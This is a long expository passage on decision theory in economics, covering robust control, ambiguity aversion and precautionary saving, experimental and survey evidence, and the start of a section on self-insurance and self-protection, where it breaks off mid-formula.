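Doubt can also explain why investors demand a higher premium for risk in bad times. The consumer in Hansen and Sargent's 2010 paper has two models of US consumption growth, which fit the data from 1948 to 2009 about equally well. In one, growth in one quarter barely predicts growth in the next. In the other, growth has a slow-moving component, so a slump can last for years. The consumer updates the probabilities of the models as data come in, but he distrusts those probabilities and gives extra weight to whichever model is worse for him, usually the one with long slumps. He therefore treats good news as temporary and bad news as lasting, and the premium he demands for risk rises in downturns.

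### How much doubt is reasonable

Economists who can choose any σ can explain almost any price of risk, so they need a limit on σ. The breakdown point is a poor limit because it only marks where the mathematics stops working. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a better one in 1952, in a remark that Sargent and his coauthors later used as an epigraph. He suggested that planning for the worst case is reasonable only if the worst case is itself reasonable according to one's own beliefs.

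Suppose a sample of data is equally likely to have come from the approximating model or the worst-case model, and you pick the one that makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is your chance of picking wrong. It is 0.5 if the models are identical and approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini regard doubt as plausible if this probability is above about 0.2. Unlike σ, this probability does not change if income is measured in dollars instead of thousands of dollars.

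QuantEcon calculates the detection error probability for the running example, treating each period as a quarter. With σ at 60 percent of the breakdown point, the probability is 0.33 with 40 quarters of data and 0.02 with 160. The same doubt is therefore reasonable for someone with ten years of data but far-fetched for someone with forty. With 40 quarters, the probability is still 0.203 when σ is almost at the breakdown point, so the test does not rule out any σ below that point.

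These figures probably make doubt look more reasonable than it is, because the simulations start with the consumer at his bliss point, where the opponent does not shift the shock. If the consumer starts well below that point, the shifts are larger from the beginning and easier to detect.

It is also unclear whose data should count. An economist can use decades of national accounts, but a worker deciding how much to save may have seen only a few years of pay in his current job. By this test, the worker may reasonably doubt much more than the economist.

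Detection errors also limit how much doubt can add to the price of risk. Suppose the opponent lowers the average of one shock by v standard deviations every quarter. After T quarters the detection error probability is Φ(−v√T/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Keeping this probability at 0.2 or higher requires v to be at most 0.27 with 40 quarters of data and 0.13 with 160. Doubt adds v to the price of risk, so the 0.15 in the example above would be acceptable with ten years of data but not with forty.

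### Doubt and limited attention

Luo and Young add rational inattention, an idea from Christopher Sims. Their consumer can take in only a limited amount of information each period, so he observes his own wealth with noise and notices changes gradually. At an interest rate of 2 percent, if he corrects a fifth of his error each period, changes in his estimate of his wealth have 19 percent more variance than the wealth shocks themselves. The extra noise lets the opponent do more harm, so inattention makes a doubting consumer save more. Doubt in turn makes him want to pay closer attention. If he also distrusts the way he updates his estimate, he relies more on new information and saves less, but this effect is tiny.

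Combining inattention and doubt fits household data better than either feature alone. In Luo and Young's US data for 1980 to 1996, consumption growth was on average 0.21 times as volatile as income growth. The predicted ratio is 0.14 for an attentive, trusting consumer and about 0.15 for an inattentive one who corrects a fifth of his error. Adding doubt to inattention raises the ratio to 0.20, at a detection error probability of 0.30. Luo, Jun Nie and Young had already used doubt in 2012 to explain how volatile consumption is in small open economies.

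This fit is not evidence that households doubt their income models. Luo and Young prove that their inattentive doubter, too, consumes exactly like an equally inattentive consumer who has no doubts but is more patient. By their formula, a trusting consumer with a discount factor of 0.987 instead of 0.980 would also produce 0.20, and nobody knows households' discount factors precisely enough to rule out such a small difference. Asset prices are better evidence. Inattention makes the worst-case shifts larger, and Luo and Young find that this raises the price of risk enough to match observed returns at reasonable detection error probabilities, without habit formation.

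### Does distrust explain any saving?

One could object that doubts do not help explain saving if their effect cannot be detected in saving data. If a patient consumer without doubts would save the same amount, patience is the simpler explanation and σ is unnecessary.

The standard reply is that a model of saving should also explain asset prices, which patience cannot do. This is a good reason to prefer doubt to patience, but a strong aversion to risk in future utility leads to the same saving and asset prices as doubt. Thomas Tallarini interpreted similar preferences as risk aversion in 2000. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* returns to his numbers and uses detection error probabilities to judge how much doubt they would represent. A level of risk aversion that seems absurd can correspond to a modest amount of doubt, which makes doubt the more believable explanation without proving it.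 The reply also holds only if the people whose saving we want to explain are the ones who set asset prices, and many households own no shares.

Economists could also tell doubt from patience without asset prices, by watching what people save when their incomes become less stable. Both theorems hold the income process fixed, and the formula for β̂ contains α², which rises with the variance of the permanent income shock. A doubter with σ = −0.02 matches the trusting consumer at a discount factor of 0.941. If the standard deviation of the shock doubles, the trusting consumer keeps the same saving rule, but the doubter would need a discount factor of 0.916 to go on matching him. If the doubter's patience has not changed, he now saves more than the trusting consumer. This test would not separate doubt from prudence, because a prudent consumer also saves more when risk rises. Separating those two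 would require a case in which income became more ambiguous without becoming riskier.

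## Saving when the probabilities of future income are unknown

Income can become more ambiguous without becoming riskier. The household in the first examples has 100 now and will get either 100 or 50 next period, and so far it has known that the chance of getting 50 is 0.3. Suppose instead that it has two forecasts of that chance, 0.1 and 0.5, and finds them equally credible. The average is still 0.3, so a household that simply averages its forecasts still saves 11.0. It would save 4.4 if it were sure of the optimistic forecast and 15.9 if it were sure of the pessimistic one.

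A household with maxmin preferences saves the full 15.9. The pessimistic forecast gives the lower expected utility however much the household saves, so it plans as though that forecast were certain. Under smooth preferences, saving depends on more than how distrustful the household is, and some households save less than 11.0.

### The saving condition

In the two-period version of the smooth model, the household chooses s to maximise

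u(w − s) + β φ⁻¹( Σ_π μ(π) φ(U_π) )

where U_π = E_π[u(y + Rs)] is next period's expected utility under forecast π and μ(π) is the weight the household gives to that forecast. The inverse function φ⁻¹ turns the average back into ordinary units of utility, so that the household can compare it with utility today. If there is only one forecast, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel and the problem becomes the familiar one with known odds.

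Write x̂ for the whole term φ⁻¹(…), the sure level of utility that the household finds as good as its ambiguous prospect. The best s then satisfies

u′(w − s) = βR Σ_π μ(π) φ′(U_π) E_π[u′(y + Rs)] / φ′(x̂)

Osaki and Schlesinger (2014), in *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity*, split the right-hand side into two effects. One way to write the split is

u′(w − s) = βR × A × Σ_π μ̂(π) E_π[u′(y + Rs)]

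with

μ̂(π) = μ(π) φ′(U_π) / Σ_π μ(π) φ′(U_π) and A = Σ_π μ(π) φ′(U_π) / φ′(x̂)

The new weights μ̂ sum to one and are tilted towards the bad forecasts, like the distorted probability that Alary and colleagues derived. The factor A multiplies the value of every outcome next period, whichever forecast is right.

### The shift towards the bad forecast

With φ(x) = −exp(−5x), A is exactly 1, so this case isolates the shift in weights. For each forecast, there is a sure level of consumption that the household finds equally good. With logarithmic utility, the coefficient 5 means that the household treats uncertainty about this level as someone with a relative risk aversion of 6 would treat a gamble with known odds, although its own relative risk aversion towards known odds is only 1.

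Suppose the household saves 13.7. It will then have 113.7 or 63.7 to spend. The optimistic forecast gives 0.23 more expected utility than the pessimistic one, so the pessimistic one gets exp(5 × 0.23), or about 3.2, times the weight of the other. That is a weight of 0.76, and the household acts as though the chance of low income were 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.76 × 0.5 ≈ 0.40. With that chance the condition becomes

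1/86.3 ≈ 0.596/113.7 + 0.404/63.7

and both sides are about 0.01159. So the household saves 13.7, which is 2.7 more than if it knew the odds. The imaginary opponent of robust control would produce the same answer if he could change only the weights on the two forecasts, at a price of θ = 1/5.

### Why next period can count for more or less

The size of A depends on how the household's aversion to ambiguity changes as it becomes better off. Economists usually measure this aversion with the coefficient of absolute ambiguity aversion, α(x) = −φ″(x)/φ′(x), where x is expected utility. A is at least 1 for every possible spread of forecasts if and only if α never rises with x. If α rises, A is below 1. Absolute ambiguity aversion is called decreasing if α falls with x and constant if α stays the same.

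Berger (2014) gives a short proof in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*. If α is decreasing, then −φ′ is more concave than φ and so gives a lower sure equivalent for the same uncertain prospect. The level of utility at which φ′ equals its average across the forecasts therefore lies below x̂. Since φ′ is decreasing, its average is larger than φ′(x̂), so the numerator of A exceeds the denominator. The argument has the same form as Kimball's for decreasing risk aversion.

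As Suen explains, saving raises next period's expected utility under every forecast. If better-off households mind ambiguity less, saving also makes the household's remaining doubt bother it less. If better-off households mind ambiguity more, the doubt bothers it more, which offsets part of the gain. When the forecasts do not differ much, A is approximately 1 − ½α′(x)σ², where σ² is the variance of expected utility across forecasts.

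The table shows the same household with three versions of φ. The constants 4.8 and 4.2 keep α between about 2 and 6 at the relevant levels of utility, so the household is not vastly more averse to ambiguity in one version than in another.

| Household | Chance of low income it acts on | A | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of getting 85 | – | – | 7.5 |
| Knows that the chance is 0.3 | 0.30 | 1 | 11.0 |
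| Two forecasts, φ(x) = −(4.8 − x)², α increasing | 0.39 | 0.92 | 9.7 |
| Two forecasts, φ(x) = −exp(−5x), α constant | 0.40 | 1 | 13.7 |
| Two forecasts, φ(x) = log(x − 4.2), α decreasing | 0.36 | 1.05 | 14.7 |
| Two forecasts, maxmin | 0.50 | 1 | 15.9 |

The household with increasing ambiguity aversion acts as if the probability of low income were 0.39, and that pessimism alone would lead it to save about 13.2. But it also values next period's utility 8 percent less, as though it had become less patient, so it saves 9.7. This is less than it would save if it knew the probabilities, even though it dislikes ambiguity and has convex marginal utility.

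Greater ambiguity aversion need not mean more saving either. At both forecasts this household is more averse to ambiguity than one with φ(x) = −exp(−2x), which saves 12.2. Osaki and Schlesinger prove that, of two people with the same u, the same forecasts and constant α, the one with the higher α saves more, provided that the forecasts can be ordered from good to bad. In the example, raising α from 5 to 10 increases saving from 13.7 to 15.1, and saving approaches the maxmin figure as α grows.

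Osaki and Schlesinger note that many models of ambiguity, including multiplier preferences, imply a constant α, and that Johannes Gierlinger and Christian Gollier regard a decreasing α as the natural assumption, by analogy with risk. But ordinary functions can also produce an increasing α. Suppose the household has standard power functions, with a relative risk aversion of 2 towards known odds and 6 towards uncertainty about the forecasts. Together these make α rise with expected utility. The effect on saving is small here, because A is 0.97. The shift towards the bad forecast outweighs it, and the household saves 14.5, compared with 12.7 under known odds. Saving seems to fall only when α rises steeply, as it does for the quadratic φ in the table.

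### Quadratic utility

Osaki and Schlesinger isolate A by assuming quadratic utility and forecasts that all have the same average income, as with a worker who is sure of his average pay but not of how much it will vary. Marginal utility is then linear, so a unit saved is worth the same under every forecast. Shifting weight between forecasts therefore has no effect, which leaves only A. Compared with someone whose income is certain, the worker saves more if α is decreasing, the same if it is constant, and less if it is increasing.

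In the last case, ambiguity leaves total precautionary saving below zero. By continuity, the result also holds if marginal utility is very slightly convex and φ′ is slightly convex too. Prudence towards risk together with a convex φ′ therefore does not guarantee any precautionary saving. A convex φ′ is the direct analogue of Kimball's condition, but φ′ is already convex when α is constant, and A is still only 1. *Prudence with Respect to Ambiguity* (Baillon, 2017) defines prudence towards ambiguity through people's choices rather than a particular formula, which makes it possible to measure in the laboratory.

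### Can the forecasts be ranked?

The shift in weights raises saving only if the forecast the household fears most is also the one under which a unit saved is worth most. This condition clearly holds in the running example, where the pessimistic forecast only makes the bad year more likely, but it does not always hold.

Suppose the household's employer will switch to either a fixed salary of 75 or a commission that brings in 160 or 40 with equal probability, and the household gives the two plans equal weight. If it treated these weights as known probabilities, it would save 14.2. At that level of saving, commission gives higher expected utility than the fixed salary (4.58 against 4.49). It also gives higher expected marginal utility, because extra savings raise utility a lot when income is only 40. An ambiguity-averse household puts more weight on the plan with lower expected utility, the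 fixed salary, where it needs a smaller buffer. It therefore saves 13.9 with φ(x) = −exp(−5x) and only 12.5 with maxmin preferences. A is 1 in both cases, so the lower saving does not come from a decline in patience.

The theorems rule out such cases in one of two ways. Osaki and Schlesinger assume that stochastic dominance orders the forecasts. In the simplest version, the better forecast gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given income. Weaker versions also order forecasts that differ in their spread, or in how lopsided they are towards bad outcomes, but they require more assumptions about u, whose successive derivatives must alternate in sign up to one order higher than the order of dominance. Logarithmic utility meets this condition at every order. The commission and the fixed salary cannot be ranked this way, because the commission has both the higher average and the larger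 spread.

The other way is to restrict u. In a separate letter on saving, Berger (2014) shows that no ranking is needed if utility is linear or exponential and α is decreasing. Under exponential utility, the forecast with the lower expected utility has the higher expected marginal utility, because the two are proportional with opposite signs. Berger also shows that when the doubts concern the probability of one particular event, such as the household's bad year, decreasing ambiguity aversion and convex marginal utility are enough.

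### Certain, risky and ambiguous income

Most of these results compare ambiguous income with risky income, whose odds are known. Suen also compares both with certain income. He calls a person risk-prudent if risky income makes him save more than certain income, ambiguity-prudent if ambiguous income makes him save more than risky income, and mixed-prudent if ambiguous income makes him save more than certain income. The household with the quadratic φ is mixed-prudent but not ambiguity-prudent. Risk raises its saving from 7.5 to 11.0 and ambiguity lowers it to 9.7, so its total precautionary saving is still positive.

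Suen uses three functions instead of two to find out which attitudes produce each result. The function u describes the person's attitude to known risk and converts each forecast into the sure consumption he finds equally good. The function v describes his attitude to not knowing which of these amounts is right, and V describes how willing he is to move consumption between periods. The φ of the smooth model is then φ(x) = v(u⁻¹(x)), and he is ambiguity-averse exactly when v is more concave than u. The model used so far is the special case V = u.

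Mixed prudence holds if u and v both show decreasing absolute risk aversion, so that larger savings make the household less cautious about known gambles and about doubtful forecasts. The household does not have to dislike ambiguity. With logarithmic u and V and v(c) = √c, it likes ambiguity and saves 10.6, which is less than the 11.0 it would save with known odds but more than the 7.5 it would save with a certain income. It does not have to dislike risk either. If u is linear and both v and V are −c⁻⁵, the household is indifferent to known gambles and would save 7.5 if the chance were known to be 0.3, but it saves 9.2 with the two forecasts, and the extra 1.7 is entirely due to ambiguity.

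Ambiguity prudence requires more, and Suen's conditions for it resemble those of Osaki and Schlesinger. For exponential utility, he replaces Berger's condition of decreasing ambiguity aversion with a weaker one, that v has constant or decreasing absolute risk aversion. This explains an example that Osaki and Schlesinger worked out by direct calculation, in which u is exponential, φ(x) = −x² for negative x, and α is increasing, but ambiguity always raises saving. In this example v is also exponential, so its absolute risk aversion is constant and Suen's condition holds.

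The table lists the conditions. In every row, the person is risk-averse, or at least not risk-seeking, and only income is ambiguous. An ambiguous return on savings can have the opposite effect.

| Source | Preferences | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaki and Schlesinger | u quadratic, φ concave | All have the same average income | Compared with certain income, saving is higher, equal or lower as α is decreasing, constant or increasing |
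| Osaki and Schlesinger | Derivatives of u alternate in sign up to order N + 1, φ concave, α decreasing or constant | Ranked by stochastic dominance of order N | Ambiguous income leads to more saving than known odds |
| Berger | u linear or exponential, φ concave, α decreasing | Any | Ambiguous income leads to at least as much saving as known odds |
| Suen | V more concave than v, v more concave than u, u′ and v′ convex | Any | Ambiguous income leads to at least as much saving as certain income |
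| Suen | u and v both with decreasing absolute risk aversion | Any | Ambiguous income leads to at least as much saving as certain income |
| Suen | V at least as concave as u, u′ convex, φ concave, α decreasing | Ranked by first-order dominance | Ambiguous income leads to at least as much saving as known odds, and known odds to at least as much as certain income |
| Suen | u exponential, v more concave than u and with decreasing absolute risk aversion | Any | Ambiguous income leads to at least as much saving as known odds |

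Suen adds technical conditions to some of his results to ensure a single best level of saving. His first row does not apply to the model with V = u, because V in that model cannot be more concave than v if the person dislikes ambiguity. The second row does apply, and it covers the household with φ(x) = −exp(−5x).

These conditions on α come from the assumption that ambiguity concerns only next period's utility. Peter (2019), in *Revisiting precautionary saving under ambiguity*, drops this assumption and lets utility depend jointly on consumption today and tomorrow. Ambiguity and greater ambiguity aversion then both raise an ambiguity-averse person's saving, whatever the higher derivatives of φ. When φ applies to lifetime utility, φ′ weights both the cost and the benefit of saving, so a factor like A, which raises or lowers only the benefit, cannot arise. Whether increasing ambiguity aversion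 can reduce saving therefore depends partly on whether φ applies to next period's utility or to lifetime utility, and saving behaviour alone offers little guidance on which is right.

### Adding ambiguity to income that is already ambiguous

In all these comparisons, the household starts out knowing the probabilities of its future income. In practice, people are usually already unsure of them, and a recession or a new technology makes them less sure. Kajii and Xue (2016), in *Precautionary saving with changing income ambiguity*, study how such an increase in ambiguity affects saving.

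They first define "more ambiguous" using an imagined signal that would reveal which forecast is right, although the household has to decide on its saving before it sees the signal. The more the signal would reveal about income, the more ambiguous the income is. If the signal carries no information about income, the household has one forecast and its income is only risky. If the signal would reveal next period's income exactly, the income is purely ambiguous. Making income more ambiguous splits existing forecasts into more extreme ones with the same average, which leaves the overall chance of each income unchanged. In the example, the household can go from a single forecast of a 0.3 chance of low income to forecasts of 0.2 and 0.4, then 0.1 and 0.5, then 0 and 0.6. In the purely ambiguous case, it gives a weight of 0.7 to a forecast that income will certainly be high and 0.3 to one that it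 will certainly be low. With φ(x) = −exp(−5x), it saves 11.0, 11.7, 13.7, 16.1 and 22.7 in these five cases, respectively.

Saving does not always rise along such a path. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1 and 0.5, and only the optimistic one is split, into 0 and 0.2. The household with φ(x) = −exp(−5x) raises its saving from 13.70 to 13.79, but a much more averse household, with φ(x) = −exp(−20x), lowers it from 15.84 to 15.81. The decrease is tiny, but it rules out a general theorem that saving rises, even when α is constant and the forecasts have a clear ranking. Before the split, the more averse household put nearly 99 percent of its weight on the pessimistic forecast of 0.5. The forecast of 0.2 worries it more than 0.1 did, so it moves some weight from 0.5 to 0.2 and saves less.

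The difficulty comes from dividing by φ′(x̂) in the formula. When the household starts from known odds, x̂ is its expected utility, and φ′(x̂) cancels. When its income is already ambiguous, further ambiguity raises the numerator but also lowers x̂, which raises φ′(x̂), and either increase can be larger. Kajii and Xue note this complication and say that a matching result does not seem to exist in the model with φ⁻¹.

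They respond by leaving φ⁻¹ out. Their household maximises today's utility, given by a separate function, plus β Σ_π μ(π) φ(U_π). More ambiguity then always leads to at least as much saving if u′ and φ′ are convex, φ is concave and a condition they call Risk Comonotonicity holds at the original level of saving. This condition requires any forecast with higher expected utility to have lower expected marginal utility. φ′(U_π) and expected marginal utility then rise and fall together, so spreading out the forecasts makes the average of their product larger than the product of their averages. Because φ′ is convex, spreading out the forecasts also raises the average of φ′(U_π). Both effects increase the value of saving, and without φ⁻¹ there is no denominator to offset them.

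Risk Comonotonicity holds when the forecasts are ranked by first-order or second-order stochastic dominance, and it fails for the fixed salary and the commission. Kajii and Xue show that their result requires this condition, because whenever it fails at some level of saving, there is a φ, an initial wealth and a less ambiguous starting point for which more ambiguity makes the household save less.

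When φ applies to utility in both periods, the theorem is cleaner, but φ affects saving even when income is not ambiguous. Osaki and Schlesinger found that, in this version, a person with quadratic utility and a single known forecast would still save extra. They thought this undesirable, so they kept φ⁻¹. Without φ⁻¹, the household in the running example, with φ(x) = −exp(−5x), saves 9.5 when it knows that the chance is 0.3, instead of 11.0, and 11.2 with forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5. Ambiguity still adds to its saving, but the baseline is different because φ now also determines how readily the household shifts utility between periods.

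Peter derives a different condition in his model of lifetime utility. People who perceive more ambiguity save more if relative prudence in their ambiguity preferences, usually defined as −xφ‴(x)/φ″(x), is at most 2. The household in the running example illustrates where the 2 comes from. Let z be expected utility measured from its level under the worst forecast. The value of an extra unit saved falls linearly as z rises, so saving depends on the average of z under the distorted weights, which is E[zφ′(z)]/E[φ′(z)], where E averages over the forecasts. Spreading out the forecasts raises the denominator if φ′ is convex and lowers the numerator if zφ′(z) is concave. For an ambiguity-averse household, zφ′(z) is concave exactly when relative prudence is at most 2. When both conditions hold, the average of z falls and the household saves more.

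For φ(x) = −exp(−kx), relative prudence measured in this way is kz. After the optimistic forecast splits into 0 and 0.2, the best forecast is about 0.29 units of utility above the worst. Relative prudence therefore reaches 1.4 for the household with k = 5, which saves more after the split, and 5.6 for the household with k = 20, which saves less. The bound of 2 is sufficient but not necessary, since the household with k = 5 exceeds it in the purely ambiguous case and still saves the most there. Whether a household meets the bound also depends on where the zero of utility is set. If z were measured from a much lower point, both households would be far above 2.

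## Do people who dislike ambiguity save more? Experiments and surveys

In theory, whether ambiguity raises a household's saving depends on the shapes of u and φ and on whether the household can rank its forecasts. Economists have tested parts of this theory. In laboratories, they have measured people's attitudes to ambiguity with bets on cards, without observing their saving. In household surveys, they have measured how spending changes as people become more or less uncertain, without separating ambiguity from risk. Both lines of work are consistent with precautionary saving, but neither shows whether people who dislike ambiguity save more than others.

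### Giving up a red king or a black one

Suen's ambiguity prudence is about saving, while Baillon's is about bets. Baillon, Schlesinger and van de Kuilen (2017), in *Measuring higher order ambiguity preferences*, illustrate Baillon's version with a deck of eight cards, either all red or all black. Two of the cards are kings, two are queens, and the other four are either all jacks or all aces. You win €30 if you draw a king, a black queen or a red jack, but you must choose whether red kings or black kings stop winning. The table shows your chance of winning with each possible deck.

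| Deck | Give up the red king | Give up the black king |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with jacks | 50% | 25% |
| Black, with aces | 50% | 25% |
| Red, with jacks | 50% | 75% |
| Red, with aces | 0% | 25% |

If the four decks are equally likely, both choices give an average chance of 37.5 percent, and the chances are equally spread around it. But giving up the red king makes the chance in one deck much lower than in the other three, while giving up the black king makes it much higher. An ambiguity-prudent person gives up the black king. He takes the loss in the black deck, where the jacks make no difference, and keeps his red kings for the deck in which he does not know whether he has any jacks.

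The smooth model shows which property of φ is at work. Let winning be worth 1 unit of utility and losing 0, so that expected utility is the chance of winning. Giving up the black king is then better than giving up the red one by

¼[φ(0.75) − 3φ(0.5) + 3φ(0.25) − φ(0)]

This is zero if φ is quadratic and positive if φ‴ is positive. Baillon proved that a person makes the prudent choice in every such pair of bets exactly when φ‴ is positive, and that people with multiplier preferences always make the prudent choice. Laeven and Stadje (2025) proposed another definition based only on choices and derived what it requires in other models of ambiguity.

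Anyone who is averse to ambiguity and has a constant or decreasing α gives up the black king, so the test could have produced evidence against the assumption behind most of the theorems on saving. It cannot confirm that assumption, because φ‴ can also be positive when α is increasing. The test also does not identify the people who save more. The ambiguity-loving household with v(c) = √c saved less under ambiguity than with known odds, but it would also give up the black king, because its φ, e^(x/2), has a positive third derivative. It would be attracted by the deck with the 75 percent chance.

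Baillon also reports that ambiguity prudence correlates with people's financial behaviour. This is encouraging, but education or wealth could affect both how people bet and how they manage their money.

### What the students chose

Baillon and colleagues gave choices of this kind to 199 students in Rotterdam. Each student made 15 choices between gambles with known odds and 15 between ambiguous ones, and five in each set tested prudence. At the end they played one randomly drawn task for up to €45. Since students might suspect that someone had stacked the decks, the experimenters let them swap the colours or cards on which they won, which they did in 21 percent of their choices.

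On average, the students made the prudent choice in 3.10 of the five ambiguous tasks (62 percent), compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With known odds, the average was 3.54 (71 percent). The 70 students who avoided ambiguity most consistently were prudent on average, while the choices of the 24 who sought it out did not differ significantly from chance. The typical student therefore tended to choose as the theory requires, but not strongly. Students who did the ambiguous tasks first made the prudent choice about 6 percentage points less often.

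Two other findings complicate the link to saving. Students who were prudent towards risk were no more likely than others to be prudent towards ambiguity (the correlation was 0.01). With only five choices per student the measure was noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero, but the result is still a reason not to guess how people will handle ambiguity from how they handle known gambles. Also, 142 of the 199 students preferred an ambiguous bet, with a chance of winning anywhere between 0 and two thirds, to a known chance of one third. Many people like ambiguity when a gain is unlikely. When gains were likelier, most students avoided it. A salaried worker, who will probably keep his job, is closer to that second case, while a freelancer hoping for one big contract may like ambiguity.

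Cornand, Erazo Diaz and colleagues (2023), in *On the robustness of higher order attitudes to ambiguity framing*, repeated the tasks with 209 students in Lyon and added mirror images of the ambiguous ones. The mirror images present the ambiguity as being about the chance of getting the smaller prize instead of the larger one. The bets are the same, because the two chances add up to one, and none of the models discussed so far gives a reason to treat them differently. Yet the students were more averse to ambiguity in the mirror version and made the prudent choice less often. When the fixed change in the odds was an improvement instead of a loss, the mirror version made them more prudent.

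The effect on ambiguity aversion was largest among students with the lowest scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer, and it disappeared among those with the highest scores. The effect on prudence was unrelated to the scores, so simple confusion may not explain it. People usually think of unemployment as the chance of something bad, and that wording made the Lyon students less prudent when they had to bear a loss. The φ that fits a person's answers about winning €30 may therefore not fit how he saves against the chance of losing his job.

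### From bets to household budgets

Panel surveys can measure ambiguity aversion in ordinary households. For the LISS panel's *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice*, 1,933 members of a Dutch panel completed three games in January 2010. In each round they chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, and the survey then adjusted the known odds in response to their answer until they had no preference. Someone who is indifferent between a known chance of 40 percent and an ambiguous one that averages 50 percent is giving up ten percentage points to avoid ambiguity. This measures ambiguity aversion separately from attitudes to risk. It does not measure prudence, however, and as its title indicates, the questionnaire was about how households invest, not how much they save.

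*Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) derives a measure of ambiguity aversion from multiplier preferences and applies it to the American and Dutch populations. In principle, such a measure could supply the θ that a robust model of saving needs. The difficulty is that the bets are small. Under multiplier preferences, a person values an ambiguous bet with an average chance of one half at −θ log(½ + ½e^(−U/θ)), where U is the utility of the prize. If he is indifferent between this bet and a known chance of 40 percent, θ is about 1.2 times U. If the prize is €30, he spends €20,000 a year and his utility is logarithmic, then U is 0.0015 and θ is about 0.0018.

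The household that saved 13.7 in the running example has a θ of 0.2, roughly a hundred times higher than the 0.0018 implied by the small bet. With a θ of 0.0018, it would put practically all its weight on the pessimistic forecast and save 15.9, the same as a maxmin household. An ordinary dislike of ambiguity in a small bet would thus imply the most extreme caution about income. People probably consider a small bet by itself, not as part of their yearly budget. If so, economists can use their answers to rank people by ambiguity aversion, but cannot simply put the resulting θ into a model of saving.

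### Spending after households became less uncertain

Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, ran a randomised experiment in a European Central Bank survey of households in the six largest euro-area economies. In September 2020 they asked 10,248 respondents for the lowest and highest growth rates they thought likely for the euro area over the next 12 months. From these they calculated each respondent's expected growth rate and a standard deviation, their measure of uncertainty.

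They then divided the respondents at random into five groups of about 2,050. The control group received no information. A second group learned that professional forecasters, on average, expected growth of 5.6 percent in 2021. A third learned that the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts were 4.8 percentage points apart, a large gap by historical standards. A fourth learned both facts. The fifth learned how much forecasters disagreed about each respondent's own country, but this barely changed the group's beliefs about the euro area, so the main analysis leaves it out.

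News that the experts disagreed made most respondents more certain, because their own lowest and highest guesses were on average 9.5 points apart. Only those who had been very certain became less so.

With expected growth held fixed, an extra percentage point of uncertainty, about one standard deviation, reduced respondents' reported monthly spending by 3.4 percent after one month (5,254 households) and by 3.1 percent after four (4,747 households). A household that spends €1,500 a month would cut back by about €50. The estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the one-month estimate runs from 0.1 to 6.8 percent, and the four-month estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

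The experiment measured spending rather than saving, but lower spending probably meant higher saving here. Although the spending total excludes debt repayments and large purchases, more uncertain respondents were also less likely to buy holidays or luxury goods. A paragraph about growth forecasts is unlikely to have changed anyone's income within a month, so the money they did not spend probably went into savings or debt repayments. Patience and doubt have the same effect on saving, but randomisation separates them because each group contained a similar mix of patient and impatient households.

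Separating uncertainty from expected income is harder, because people who become less certain about the economy usually become gloomier too. Coibion and colleagues conclude that expected growth hardly matters for spending, but their estimate seems consistent with a larger effect. Each extra point of expected growth went with 0.8 percent less spending, so a one-standard-deviation rise in growth forecasts, 6 points, went with nearly 5 percent less. The sign is odd, and the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. The group that learned only about the disagreement provides better support for their conclusion. Its growth forecasts hardly changed, yet members with very high or very low initial forecasts, who tended to be the least certain, later spent more than similar people in the control group.

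Coibion and colleagues review earlier studies of households, which had mixed results. Christelis and colleagues (2020) found strong precautionary saving among people who were unsure about their future consumption, whereas Khan and Knotek (2011) found that uncertainty had modest effects on household spending at best. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) found that people who came to think a recession more likely planned to consume less, but a likely recession both lowers expected income and makes it less certain.

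All of these studies measure risk or uncertainty in general. In the euro-area experiment, a respondent who is sure of the odds and one who has no idea of them could name the same lowest and highest growth rates, and the formula would assign them the same uncertainty. Hearing that forecasters disagree is much like being given several forecasts, as in the smooth model, but households with extreme initial forecasts spent about as much after hearing this as after hearing the average forecast. Ordinary prudence towards risk could explain the whole effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence for precautionary saving, but it does not show whether households know the odds or distrust them.

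To isolate ambiguity, economists would have to keep the average odds the same and change only how well people know them. They could tell one random group of workers that experts agree on a 0.3 chance of a bad year, and another that half the experts say 0.1 and half say 0.5. In the running example, the household with φ(x) = −exp(−5x) would respond to the disagreement by cutting its consumption from 89.0 to 86.3, or 3 percent. With some 5,000 households, Coibion and colleagues could only just tell an effect of about that size from zero. A sentence in a questionnaire would probably change real workers' beliefs much less than the example assumes, so a convincing test would need many more households.

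## Making losses smaller or making them rarer: insurance under ambiguity aversion

Savings help with any shortfall, but people can prepare more directly for specific losses, such as a fire or a failed harvest. The owner of a house with old wiring could install sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire, or replace the wiring, which makes a fire less likely. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) calls spending that makes a loss smaller self-insurance and spending that makes it rarer self-protection. A household's savings and a government's foreign currency reserves count as self-insurance because they soften a loss without preventing it.

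When the odds are known, people who are more averse to risk spend more on self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that they do not always spend more on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. New wiring does not rule out a fire, and an owner who pays for it and still loses the house is worse off than if she had lost it without paying for the wiring. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, notes that clean results are hard to derive even when only one loss is possible.

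Alary and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion encourages self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but that under certain conditions it makes people spend less on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. The second result may be surprising, because ambiguity aversion makes people act as though the loss were more likely.

### What the household will pay

Suppose a household has wealth of 100 and may lose 50 of it. It has logarithmic utility and two equally credible forecasts of the chance of the loss, 0.1 and 0.5. Everything happens in one period, so the household pays for protection out of the same wealth that the loss would reduce.

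With φ(x) = −exp(−5x), the pessimistic forecast gets four times the weight of the optimistic one. The household therefore acts as though the chance of the loss were p̂ = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.42, while a household that simply averages its forecasts uses 0.30. One unit paid in advance costs the household

C = p̂u′(50) + (1 − p̂)u′(100)

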